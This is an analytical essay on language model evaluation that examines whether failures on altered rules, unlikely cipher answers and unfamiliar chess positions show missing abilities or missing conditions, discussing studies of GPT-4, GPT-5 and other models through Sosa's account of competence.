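One explanation is that GPT-4 used some of the same machinery in every base. The figures don't prove this, because any method has more chances to go wrong on a longer sum, so unrelated methods could produce the same pattern. But the base-10 results alone are evidence that GPT-4 wasn't only reciting stored answers. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 probably hadn't seen and stored the answers to most of them. It more likely built answers out of parts.

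That method could still have been tied to base 10. Suppose GPT-4 had learned the sum of every pair of digits, such as that 7 and 2 make 9 and that 7 and 5 make 2 with a carry, and used these facts to work through sums column by column. It would still count as adding, but it would go wrong in base 9 wherever a column reached nine. Wu and colleagues themselves think that the models had abstract skills "to an extent", since they mostly beat chance on the variants, but that they often also relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer.

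### Whether the comparison was fair

Inferring that a skill is narrow from a lower score on the altered task assumes that the two versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues concede that they often couldn't ensure this, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. For example, base 11 has one more digit to learn than base 10, and sums in base 9 have slightly longer answers on average.

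Their selection of sums also made base 9 harder. They kept only sums whose base-9 answer differs from the base-10 answer, so that a model couldn't succeed by ignoring the instruction. The two answers are the same when no column reaches nine, so every base-9 sum in the test needed a carry. They did not filter the base-10 sums this way, but the effect can't have been large. About three quarters of random two-digit sums in base 10 need a carry, and GPT-4 got fewer than 2 percent of its base-10 sums wrong, so it could carry without difficulty in base 10 but not reliably in base 9.

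In SET the imbalance is more serious. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols, with three possible values for each. In a valid trio, every attribute is either the same on all three cards or different on all three, so any two cards determine the third. If one card shows one symbol and another shows two, the missing card must show three. Under the changed rule, two cards must share a number and the other must differ, so the missing card could show either one or two. The player has to look for two possible cards instead of one, which may explain some of the 39-point drop.

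Melodies raise a similar problem. A musician may remember a tune as a series of steps in a scale, which lets her play it equally easily in any key. Or she may remember it in one key and then transpose it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues reply that needing the extra step may already be evidence that a model learned the tune too narrowly. That seems a fair description of the model, but many competent musicians also transpose from a remembered key.

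Other flaws could have made the models look better than they were. The variants are rare in training text, but Wu and colleagues never claimed that they were absent, and they note that the internet probably contains code for upside-down drawings of some of the objects they used. Scores might drop more on a rule that was absent from a model's training text. In a few tasks, the model could also undo the change and solve the original problem. If "headphones" has replaced "dogs" in a set of premises, a model can restore the original word, reason as usual, and translate the answer. Wu and colleagues found no good way to prevent this in the logic task, which may be why the scores there held up.

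The comprehension checks also have limits. A model can pass one and still stop applying the rule halfway through a longer problem. For some tasks, the check is a small version of the task. To check comprehension of the rule that list indexes start at 1, Wu and colleagues asked for the output of very short programs. A wrong answer might mean that the model missed the rule or that it is bad at running programs.

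Finally, a better prompt might have raised the scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, and worked examples of sums did narrow the gap. They doubt that any prompt would close it completely, because it appeared in all eleven tasks, which were each worded differently.

These problems make the exact size of any one drop unreliable. They are unlikely to explain all of the drops, because they differ from task to task and some would make a drop look smaller than it really is. There is good evidence that GPT-4's success at several familiar tasks in 2023 came partly from methods that worked only under the familiar rules.

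### Whether newer models still fail

The most capable model in the later tests is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple calculations from a set of school maths problems and alters them in nine ways. Some rules change what a symbol means, for example by making + stand for multiplication. Others swap two digits, reverse the digits of every number, or make the final answer negative. A program generates new problems for each test, so a model cannot have memorised them.

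When O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule and gave no examples, GPT-5, in its default reasoning mode, got 83.7 percent of the problems right. With 512 examples added, it got 96.4 percent. About a fifth of the problems have the same answer under the ordinary rules, so a model that ignored the instruction would have scored about 20 percent. Without examples, GPT-5 still got at least roughly 80 percent of the other problems right.

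This is a much better result than GPT-4's in base 9, but the two aren't directly comparable. O'Brien and colleagues tabulate no score for the same calculations under ordinary rules, so their results don't show how large any gap is. They also change the base differently from Wu and colleagues. To calculate 123 + 10, they add the numbers in base 10, then write the result, 133, in base 8 as 205. Yet their sample hint says only that "the numeral system was changed to base 8". A model could sensibly take this to mean that 123 and 10 are base-8 numerals too, answer 133, and be marked wrong. Some of GPT-5's mistakes may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague instruction. That would also help explain why examples raised its score so much, although examples can help in other ways.

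O'Brien and colleagues found that a model specially trained on mathematics was worse than a general one at working out a changed rule. They gave 64 examples to each of two versions of Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, without stating the rule. The general version got 34.7 percent right, while the mathematical version got 20.4 percent, about what it would have scored by doing ordinary arithmetic throughout. Working out an unstated rule is harder than following a stated one, so this doesn't show that the mathematical version would have failed when told to use base 9. But it does suggest that models can get worse at noticing that a task has changed as they get better at the default version.

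Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured a drop directly in smaller models. They further trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on competition mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was correct. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite problems so that each stated a false mathematical rule and asked for the answer that followed from it. The larger model, with seven billion weights, fell from 74.8 percent accuracy on ordinary problems to 41.2 percent on the altered ones. The smaller model, with three billion, fell from 64.2 to 36.0 percent.

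Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93 percent to be unambiguous and about 95 percent to be solvable, so badly written problems can explain only a little of the fall. Their criteria did not include whether Gemini's answers were correct, and any mistakes in those answers would have counted against the models. Only some of the ordinary problems were altered, and those may have been harder or easier than the rest even before the changes.

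### What the wrong answers look like

Chen and colleagues give three examples of failure, in each of which the model gives the answer that would be right for the unaltered question. In one, the problem states that the number of divisors of a number comes from adding certain quantities instead of multiplying them. For 12, which is 2² × 3¹, adding one to each exponent gives the quantities 3 and 2. The ordinary rule multiplies these to get 6, and the new rule adds them to get 5. The model factorised 12 correctly but then multiplied and answered 6. In another, the problem defines speed as time divided by distance, but the model divided distance by time.

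Chen and colleagues take this as "definitive evidence" that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. Three chosen examples can't show that for hundreds of problems, more than a third of which the models got right. The divisor example doesn't look much like recitation, either. The model carried out a sound procedure step by step, but for a different question from the one it was given. It failed to follow an instruction, but that gives no reason to think its ordinary answers about divisors are accidental. If anything, the example is evidence that the model knows how to count divisors in the ordinary way.

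O'Brien and colleagues sorted wrong answers more systematically for Qwen2.5 72B, the largest model in its series, on the version of the test where it had to infer the rule from examples. They separated *reversions*, which are correct in ordinary arithmetic, from *novel errors*, which are wrong under both the old rule and the new one. As they supplied more examples, reversions generally became rarer and novel errors more common, which suggests that the model went from ignoring the new rule to trying to apply it and making mistakes. A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, even though the model's ordinary arithmetic may still look intact in a reversion.

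### A drop that reverses with the method of answering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tested OLMo 2 13B, an open model whose training text anyone can search. With chain of thought, its score fell from 82.0 to 25.6 percent on school word problems when they were altered, and from 89.8 to 39.3 percent on the formulas taken from their solutions. These drops are as large as GPT-4's, but they don't measure the effect of a changed rule alone. The altered set combined problems in base 2 with problems that had larger numbers or decimals, which are unusual but still follow the rules of ordinary arithmetic.

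Li and colleagues also had the model capitalise book titles. In the variant, it had to capitalise the first letter of the last word. When the model answered directly, its score fell from 87.5 percent on the usual task to 47.8 percent on the variant. When it reasoned step by step, its score rose from 26.7 percent on the usual task to 53.1 percent on the variant. The model's skill therefore appears to depend on the familiar rule only when it is tested on direct answers. Li and colleagues think that the model could recall well-known titles whole, and that writing out steps interfered with this.

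They also tried to trace individual steps of reasoning to the training text. For each token in a step, they listed the model's 20 most likely choices and measured how closely the model's preferences among them matched how often each choice appeared with the same context in training. Correct steps followed those frequencies more closely than incorrect ones on the ordinary tasks, but less closely on the altered tasks.

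This fits the idea that familiar patterns help with familiar problems and mislead on altered ones, but it doesn't show that the model copied the correct steps. People write "3 × 5 = 15" far more often than "3 × 5 = 14", so a model that really multiplied would also produce the more common text and score high on this measure without copying anything.

None of these three papers compares a frontier model's scores on the same task under ordinary and changed rules. GPT-5's results suggest that by 2025 the strongest models could follow most simple altered rules once someone stated them. The sixty-point gap between GPT-4's scores in base 10 and base 9 may therefore not persist in the frontier models of 2026, particularly when they can reason at length before answering.

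## Failures when the rules stay fixed but the case is unusual

When a model fails at a task because the particular case is unusual, even though the rules are the same, a defender can't excuse the failure by saying that the case requires a different skill. A defender of GPT-4 can say this about adding in base 9 instead of base 10, since nobody thinks less of a pianist who can't play the organ.

The best evidence of such failures comes from simple ciphers and chess. A *shift cipher* encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Moving each letter back 13 places decodes the message, whether it is a news report or gibberish. Similarly, a bishop moves diagonally whether thousands of masters have reached the position or nobody has ever seen it.

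| Ordinary case | Altered rule | Unusual instance |
|---|---|---|
| Add 27 and 15 in base 10 | Add 27 and 15 in base 9 | Add two very long numbers in base 10 |
| Decode a sensible sentence with a shift of 13 | Decode it with a shift of 12 | Decode a scrambled sentence with a shift of 13 |
| Move legally in a well-known opening | Move legally after knights and bishops swap places | Move legally with the pieces scattered at random |

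### Why unusual cases belong to the field

Each message is a separate question, so by the fixed-question test, a message's oddness belongs to the field and not to the conditions. But anyone who says that a model can decode shift ciphers includes odd messages in the field, since the rule applies to any string of letters. To exclude them, she would have to claim only that the model can decode *ordinary sentences*. That may be true of some models, but it is a smaller competence than the one she first claimed.

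A high average score doesn't solve the problem, because Sosa's formula requires that the subject would most likely be right about *any* proposition in the field. Suppose that 95 of every 100 messages a model receives are ordinary, and that it decodes all of these and none of the others. It is right 95 percent of the time, but the field includes messages that it would almost certainly get wrong, so it does not satisfy the formula.

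### Why an unlikely answer is harder

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, worked out where language models should fail before testing them. They started from the task that shapes a model most, next-word prediction, which is also called *autoregression*. A system trained this way should look for the most probable output given its input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

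The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second, the *prior*, measures how common the candidate is as a piece of text. With a cipher, the likelihood alone should determine the answer, because it is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. But neural networks rarely produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If a wrong answer keeps even a small likelihood, a high prior can make it the most probable answer.

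One of the test sentences was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." With a shift of 13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq", while "changed" would have become "punatrq", which differs by one letter. Suppose that a model gives the coded word a likelihood of 0.9 if the original was "chanted" and 0.02 if it was "changed". Suppose also that "changed" is 100 times as common as "chanted" in a sentence like this. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

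- For "chanted", the product is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- For "changed", the product is 0.02 × 100 = 2.

The model would favour "changed" by more than two to one, although the letters favour "chanted" by 45 to one. If the original word had been "changed", the same imprecision would have done no harm. The products would have been 0.9 × 100 = 90 for "changed" and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for "chanted", so the model would have favoured the right answer by 4,500 to one.

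GPT-4 did answer "changed". McCoy and colleagues made a set of such sentences by replacing one word of a likely sentence with a grammatical but unlikely one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one.

### GPT-4 on likely and unlikely answers

For the main tests, McCoy and colleagues took likely sentences from a news service. They replaced some of the words to make less likely sentences, then shuffled most of the words in those to make very unlikely ones. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" is one of their likely sentences, and "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is a very unlikely one. They gave the models 100 examples of each kind in each of several tasks. GPT-4's scores, in percent, differed greatly:

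| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51 | 13 |
| Reverse the order of a list of words | 97 | 53 |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83 | 2 |

These results come from older models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0). Across five tasks, the likelihood of the answer significantly affected every model's accuracy in the statistical sense, except for Claude 3 on forming acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on decoding ciphers, which it always got wrong. The models tended to count the items in a list more accurately when the right answer was a multiple of ten, such as 30, which appears in text much more often than 29.

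Reversal is a better test than the cipher of whether these failures are evidence against a competence. On the cipher, GPT-4 decoded only about half of even the *likely* sentences, so it was hardly reliable enough to have a competence. On reversal, it looked fully competent when the answers were likely but failed on nearly half of the unlikely ones. Reversing a list requires no knowledge of which words usually go together, so a model that applied the rule would have done equally well on likely and unlikely answers.

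The likelihood of the *input* mattered much less. When GPT-4 was given English sentences as input and had to encode them in the cipher, it got 21 percent of the likely sentences right and 11 percent of the unlikely ones. Most other tasks showed little or no effect. The exception was a task that asked for the birthdays of public figures, where every model did much better on some names than on others. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so it can answer only if the birthday was in its training data. The weak effect in the other tasks is therefore some evidence that the models were working out answers from their inputs rather than looking up stored ones.

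McCoy and colleagues claim only that models do worse on unlikely cases, not that they cannot handle them. They mostly asked simple questions without chain of thought, which is enough to compare two kinds of case but not to find the limit of what a model can do. When they asked GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, its scores rose but still depended on how likely the answer was. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, found the same dependence with single words, where GPT-4's score ranged from 26 to 70 percent. Sometimes its final answer didn't match its steps. For example, it might work out S, T, A and Z and then write "stay".

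McCoy and colleagues did not test people on these tasks. They suspect that people would be less sensitive to likelihood, because people can work through an explicit procedure, but they note that people also find likely sentences easier to process. A tired human decoder might write "changed" too, but it is harder to imagine her reversing lists almost perfectly when they make sensible sentences and failing on half when they don't.

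### Unlikely answers and rare tasks

The second factor McCoy and colleagues studied is how common the *task* is. Puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide hints and answers, so it is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. The two shifts are equally complex, but GPT-4 scored at least 50 percent with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and less than 3 percent with every other shift.

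They regard the failures that Wu and colleagues found on altered rules as a special case of this effect. However, the two factors bear differently on whether to credit GPT-4 with a competence. A low score with a shift of 12, like the failures in base 9, leaves open whether GPT-4 had a narrower competence limited to a shift of 13. Its score of 13 percent on unlikely sentences counts against even that narrower competence.

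The errors also looked different. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The answer "changed" had only one wrong letter, whereas this one shows no sign of decoding. If a model can extract almost nothing from the coded letters, every candidate has roughly the same likelihood, so the answer depends only on the prior, which favors famous quotations.

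Musawi and Lu (2025) varied both factors at once in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. They asked GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, to decode 25 short texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, using several shifts. The table gives the percentage it decoded correctly when it could write out its steps.

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
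| Nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |

GPT-4o decoded English words best with a shift of 3, the most common of these shifts. This shift gave it no advantage with nonsense words, where the scores differ by no more than three texts out of 25. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised how certain English words look after a shift of 3. Memorisation could explain the perfect score with that shift, but it less plausibly explains the 68 percent with a shift of 9, which is much rarer. The Bayesian account explains both, because a model that decodes imprecisely and is biased towards real words will do well whenever the answer consists of real words.

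### Models trained to reason at length

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model decoded 92 percent of messages in the most likely group and 47 percent in the least likely. It did almost as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had done on likely ones, but still much worse than it did on the most likely messages.

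At first, the model scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. McCoy and colleagues point out that the tests may have been too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in the list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers with less likely messages, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

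OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but reported its length in tokens. The model tended to use more tokens when the right answer was unlikely. It also used far more on the rare version of two tasks, ciphers and acronyms, but about the same number on both versions of the other three. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy, but used many more tokens for the second letters.

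This last result doesn't count against crediting the model with a competence at acronyms. Sosa defines competence in terms of reliable success, and a performer who takes longer on unusual cases but gets them right is still reliable. The extra length matters only if the model reaches its output limit or still gets the answer wrong.

Musawi and Lu found that when QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, had to decode a nonsense message, it often reached its token limit before giving a final answer, because it kept treating results that weren't English as possible errors. DeepSeek-R1, another open reasoning model, did the same with the one nonsense message they gave it, but eventually decoded it correctly. Checking for an error was reasonable, since the prompt didn't warn that the message might be nonsense. A person who decodes a message and gets gibberish should also suspect that she has used the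 wrong shift, but she shouldn't let that suspicion override a calculation she can check.

The models in these tests are now old. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty about what reasoning models are doing, even though one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026. Solving a hard problem doesn't show whether a model is still worse at easy tasks with unlikely answers. The more recent evidence on unusual cases comes from chess.

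### Chess positions that nobody has played

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on three sets of 500 positions:

- *Familiar* positions come from well-known openings. Each occurs in at least 1,000 games in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- *Near* positions result from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal starting position. None of them is in the database, but they still look something like ordinary games.
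- *Random* positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on randomly chosen squares. They obey basic constraints, such as having one king per side, but many could never arise in a real game.

They described each position to the model in a standard one-line notation and asked for the best move. They then measured how often the move was illegal and how much a legal move weakened the player's position. For the second measure they used *centipawn loss*. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn, and a chess engine, Stockfish, estimated the value of the position before and after the move:

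loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000)

The best move has a loss of 0, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. Every illegal move gets the maximum loss of 1,000, because it loses the game under the rules used in the study.

The newest models Pleiss and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both at their lowest reasoning settings in March 2026.

| Positions | Claude: illegal moves | Gemini: illegal moves | Claude: average loss | Gemini: average loss |
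|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.2% | 0.2% | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Near | 17.0% | 8.2% | 434.1 | 207.2 |
| Random | 72.0% | 51.6% | 829.7 | 728.6 |

The illegal moves are the more important result. Anyone may find it harder to choose a good move in a strange position, but the rules for legal moves are the same in all three sets, so a model that had learned them in a general form should have been able to apply them anywhere. Claude nearly always moved legally in familiar positions and usually failed to in random ones, which suggests that its legal moves in the openings depended a lot on having seen those openings.

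### Other reasons for the illegal moves

Claude's 72.0 percent overstates how often it chose illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers on random positions hit the limit before finishing. In those answers, Claude had started to reason in ordinary prose, although the prompt asked only for a move and a brief explanation in a fixed format. Nearly all 200 counted as illegal moves. Without them, the rate is 54.3 percent, still far above 2.2 percent. The remaining 300 positions may not be typical, so 54.3 percent isn't an estimate of what Claude would have scored without the limit.

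Check is a more serious complication. A player whose king is under attack must deal with the attack at once, so most moves that would normally be legal are not. The player to move was in check in 54.0 percent of the random positions, compared with 3.4 percent of the near positions and 0.4 percent of the familiar ones. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for between 57 and 97 percent of the illegal moves on the random set.

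Pleiss and colleagues say that deciding whether a move is legal does not become more difficult in random positions. The procedure may take no more steps, but skipping one causes fewer errors in the opening. A player who knows how every piece moves but never looks for checks will rarely make an illegal move in a familiar position and will often make one in a random position. Her errors come from a gap in her grasp of the rules that familiar positions seldom expose, not necessarily from how strange the board looks.

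Even among positions without check, every model made more illegal moves in the random set than in the near set, so check does not fully explain the difference. GPT-4o's rate in these positions, for example, rose from 32.7 to 51.7 percent.

### How far reasoning helped GPT-5

Pleiss and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning effort. The table shows its average centipawn loss at each level. The rounded figures are calculated from the averages and percentages they report.

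| Positions | Minimal effort | Moderate effort | Reduction | Average tokens at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | about 51 | 11.72 | 77.24% | 3,426 |
| Near | about 493 | about 72 | 85.3% | 11,800 |
| Random | about 846 | 298.81 | 64.69% | 16,953 |

With moderate reasoning effort, GPT-5 played familiar positions very well, but in random positions its average move still worsened its position by about as much as losing a knight or a bishop would. It used almost five times as many tokens on the random positions as on the familiar ones. Its average loss per move in random positions was about 16 times its loss in familiar positions at minimal effort and about 25 times at moderate effort, so more reasoning widened the gap in relative terms.

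Pleiss and colleagues conclude from this that chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. In support, they report the average reduction in loss per 1,000 tokens, which was 22.54 percent in familiar positions, 7.23 percent in near positions and 3.82 percent in random ones.

But the ranking depends on using percentages. In absolute terms, 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12 centipawns in familiar positions, 36 in near positions and 32 in random positions, so reasoning helped more in unusual positions than in familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues prefer percentages because the three sets start from very different levels, and a model that already plays an opening well has little left to gain. That is a fair reason not to rely on the absolute figures, but it does not make the percentages a measure of how much a model memorises.

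The illegal-move rates are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. At minimal effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.0 percent of the 500 near positions, scored by the starting and target squares it gave. At moderate effort it made none, although none of these positions appears in the database. In random positions, its rate on the same scoring fell from 65.0 to 12.4 percent. If reasoning only helped the model retrieve what it had seen, it should not have eliminated illegal moves in positions that the model had almost certainly never seen.

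Most of the remaining illegal moves in random positions were responses to check. GPT-5 moved illegally in 21.9 percent of the random positions where it was in check. The lowest rate that Pleiss and colleagues report for random positions without check is 0.9 percent, and GPT-5's totals imply that this was its rate at moderate effort. A strange arrangement of pieces therefore rarely led it to break the rules unless it was also in check.

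GPT-5's choice of moves remained poor. In one example, White is in check and has a pawn about to become a queen. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 ignored the check and suggested an illegal capture. At moderate effort, it noticed the check and captured the attacking piece. This move was legal, but it let Black stop the pawn and lost 992 centipawns. Knowing the rules of chess and playing well are different competences, and reasoning improved GPT-5's grasp of the rules in random positions much more than its play.

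### Difficulty, human players and notation

It is unclear how much of the poor play in random positions comes from their unfamiliarity and how much from their difficulty. Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves in any of the three sets of positions, but its average loss ranged from 3.91 to 53.73 across them. Its worst set was probably the random one, which would mean that even a specialised chess network plays much worse in such positions. This doesn't separate the two explanations, because random positions would have been unfamiliar to Leela too.

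Human scores would help, but Pleiss and colleagues didn't collect any. They expect that people would slow down in random positions and might choose worse moves, but would seldom break the rules. In support, they cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that used either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed both groups down, but both made errors less than 1 percent of the time. Because the experiment tested unfamiliar symbols in a simplified task, it doesn't show how often a novice would overlook a check with twenty pieces scattered across the board.

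The notation may also have made the task harder for the models. A model may read the description of a familiar position as a few common tokens, while the description of a random position may split into unusual fragments. Pleiss and colleagues checked that their results held for two ways of writing the move, but they described the board in only one way. Some of the illegal moves could therefore come from misreading the board rather than misapplying the rules.

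Claude and Gemini took the test only at minimal reasoning, so their rates of illegal moves in random positions may be a poor guide to how they perform with longer reasoning, which cut GPT-5's rate by about four fifths. Pleiss and colleagues recommend trying other descriptions of the board and giving the random positions to human players. Nobody appears to have published either test, or a repetition of the study with models released after February 2026.

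## Whether a failure shows a missing ability or a missing condition

Most of GPT-5's illegal chess moves in random positions disappeared when it had more room to reason, although its weights had not changed. A missing ability therefore can't explain all the earlier mistakes. Testers can examine other failures the same way, by changing only one condition and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

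### Restoring one condition at a time

Sosa gives no procedure for diagnosing a language model's failures, but his division of competence into seat, shape and situation suggests one:

1. State which questions the competence is supposed to cover, and check that the failed question is one of them.
2. Keep the weights fixed and restore one condition, such as a low temperature, a larger reasoning budget or a cleanly typed question.
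3. Check that the change doesn't give the model the answer or a method for finding it.
4. Test the model on new questions of the same kind.

| Diagnosis | Driver | Language model | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent seat | She never learned to drive | It never acquired the skill in training | More training |
| Poor shape | She is drunk | Its reasoning budget is too small | A larger budget |
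| Poor situation | She is on ice | The question is full of scanning errors | A clean copy of the question |
| Question outside the field | Someone asks her to fly a plane | It can add only in base 10, and a user asks for a sum in base 9 | A different competence |

A missing ability is the hardest diagnosis to confirm, because a tester who has restored every condition she can think of may have missed one. The diagnosis becomes more likely each time she restores a condition and the model still fails.

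The third step causes the most trouble with language models. A driver learns nothing about driving by sobering up, but many of a model's conditions consist of text, and a model can learn how to do a task from text in its context even though its weights are fixed. Success after the text is added therefore doesn't show that the model already had the ability, just as a cook who bakes a good cake from a recipe hasn't shown that she could have baked it without one.

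### What worked examples did for GPT-4

Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples, each spelling out the whole procedure, before asking it to add two-digit numbers. In the example for 25 + 68 in base 11, the first step was 5 + 8 = 12 (one eleven and two), with the 2 written down and the 1 carried. The second step was 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which gave the answer 92. The table shows the percentage of sums that GPT-4 got right.

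| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Sixteen examples eliminated about four fifths of GPT-4's errors in base 9 and nearly all of them in base 8. Wu and colleagues stress the remaining gap of 11 to 13 points in bases 9, 11 and 16. They describe the scores as levelling off. This is fair for base 9, where the last eight examples added 2.6 points, but in base 11 the last eight examples added 7.3.

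A single example lowered GPT-4's score in two of the bases, from 56.5 to 25.7 percent in base 11 and from 74.0 to 49.1 percent in base 16. GPT-4 can't have lost an ability, since its weights were the same, so the example must have interfered with whatever it would otherwise have done. Perhaps GPT-4 had been converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting back, and the example led it to state each digit sum directly, as the example did. A tester who tried only one example in base 11 would have concluded that examples don't help.

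### Two explanations of the improvement

One explanation is that GPT-4 could already add in base 9 and the examples helped it use that ability, perhaps by keeping it from reverting to base 10. Its original score of 38.6 percent would then understate its ability, as a drunk driver's test result does. The other is that GPT-4 lacked a procedure for adding in base 9 and the examples supplied one, as the recipe did for the cook. In that case, whoever wrote the examples deserves part of the credit for its later answers.

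The first explanation fits the base 8 results better. In base 8, only 16 pairs of digits add up to eight or more, and only these sums are written differently than in base 10. A two-digit example contains at most two of them. Yet one example raised GPT-4's score to 97.3 percent, so the model must already have been able to recall or work out most of the others. The example is also very unlikely to have given it the ability to carry, because it already carried reliably in base 10.

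The base 9 result is less clear. Twenty pairs of digits add up to nine or more, and 16 examples contain 32 digit sums, so the examples could have shown GPT-4 many of the sums it needed. Its score rose gradually as the number of examples grew, which would happen if it was learning those sums from the examples, but also if each example weakened a habit of adding in base 10.

Three further tests would help to separate the explanations:

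- *Examples that teach nothing about base 9.* A tester could tell GPT-4 to add in base 9 but show it worked examples only in base 10. If its score still rose to nearly 90 percent, it must already have been able to add in base 9.
- *Digit pairs that the examples leave out.* If GPT-4 did well only on sums whose digit pairs appeared in the examples, it was probably copying facts from them.
- *An invented operation.* If 16 examples were enough to teach GPT-4 an operation that it had never met, its success in base 9 after 16 examples would be little evidence of an earlier ability.

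Wu and colleagues did not design their experiment to make these comparisons, so their results leave the diagnosis in base 9 open.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists face a similar problem with people. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the knowledge that underlies a capacity, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) illustrates the difference with two students. One lacks competence but does well on a test by cheating, while the other knows the material but fails because she is anxious.

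Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's "computational capacity" to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a language model knows anything. Competence in this sense is close to what Sosa calls innermost competence, since bad conditions don't remove it. But ideal conditions can be more favorable than the normal ones Sosa requires. A model that could add in base 9 only after reading 16 worked examples might be competent by Millière and Rathkopf's definition but not by Sosa's.

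According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect Chomsky's distinction. A common problem is that people receive instructions and practice while models receive neither. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case that Andrew Lampinen found. Earlier researchers had reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." But the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

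Lampinen's result makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the models could already handle these sentences before they saw the examples. They may have learned how from the examples, just as the people may have learned from their training. Equal preparation is enough for a fair comparison, but showing that an ability was already there requires preparation that doesn't teach it.

Wu and colleagues apply the distinction to people, suggesting that they have the competence to adapt to changed rules but may need enough time to use it. They concede that their models may not have had an equivalent opportunity, but reply that worked examples can count as a larger "execution budget" and that the gap persisted with them. This reply isn't entirely convincing, because an example prescribes a method as well as giving the model more room to work. That may be why one example made GPT-4 worse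 in two number bases.

### Failures that have little to do with the skill

Millière and Rathkopf use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always means it lacks the competence being tested. They distinguish three other kinds of causes of failure.

A test may require skills other than the one it is meant to measure. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether models distinguish the grammatical "Every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "Every child have studied". They asked the model which sentence was better, and they checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. Models often did better when tested by probability. Answering the question also requires choosing between numbered options and talking about grammar, and a model can lack those skills while still using verbs correctly.

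A model may also fail because it has too little computation available. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before producing a word. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. This is clearer evidence of a missing condition than success after worked examples, because the extra rounds added no information about the problem. The original failure was therefore one of shape, since the model had the ability but too little computation to use it.

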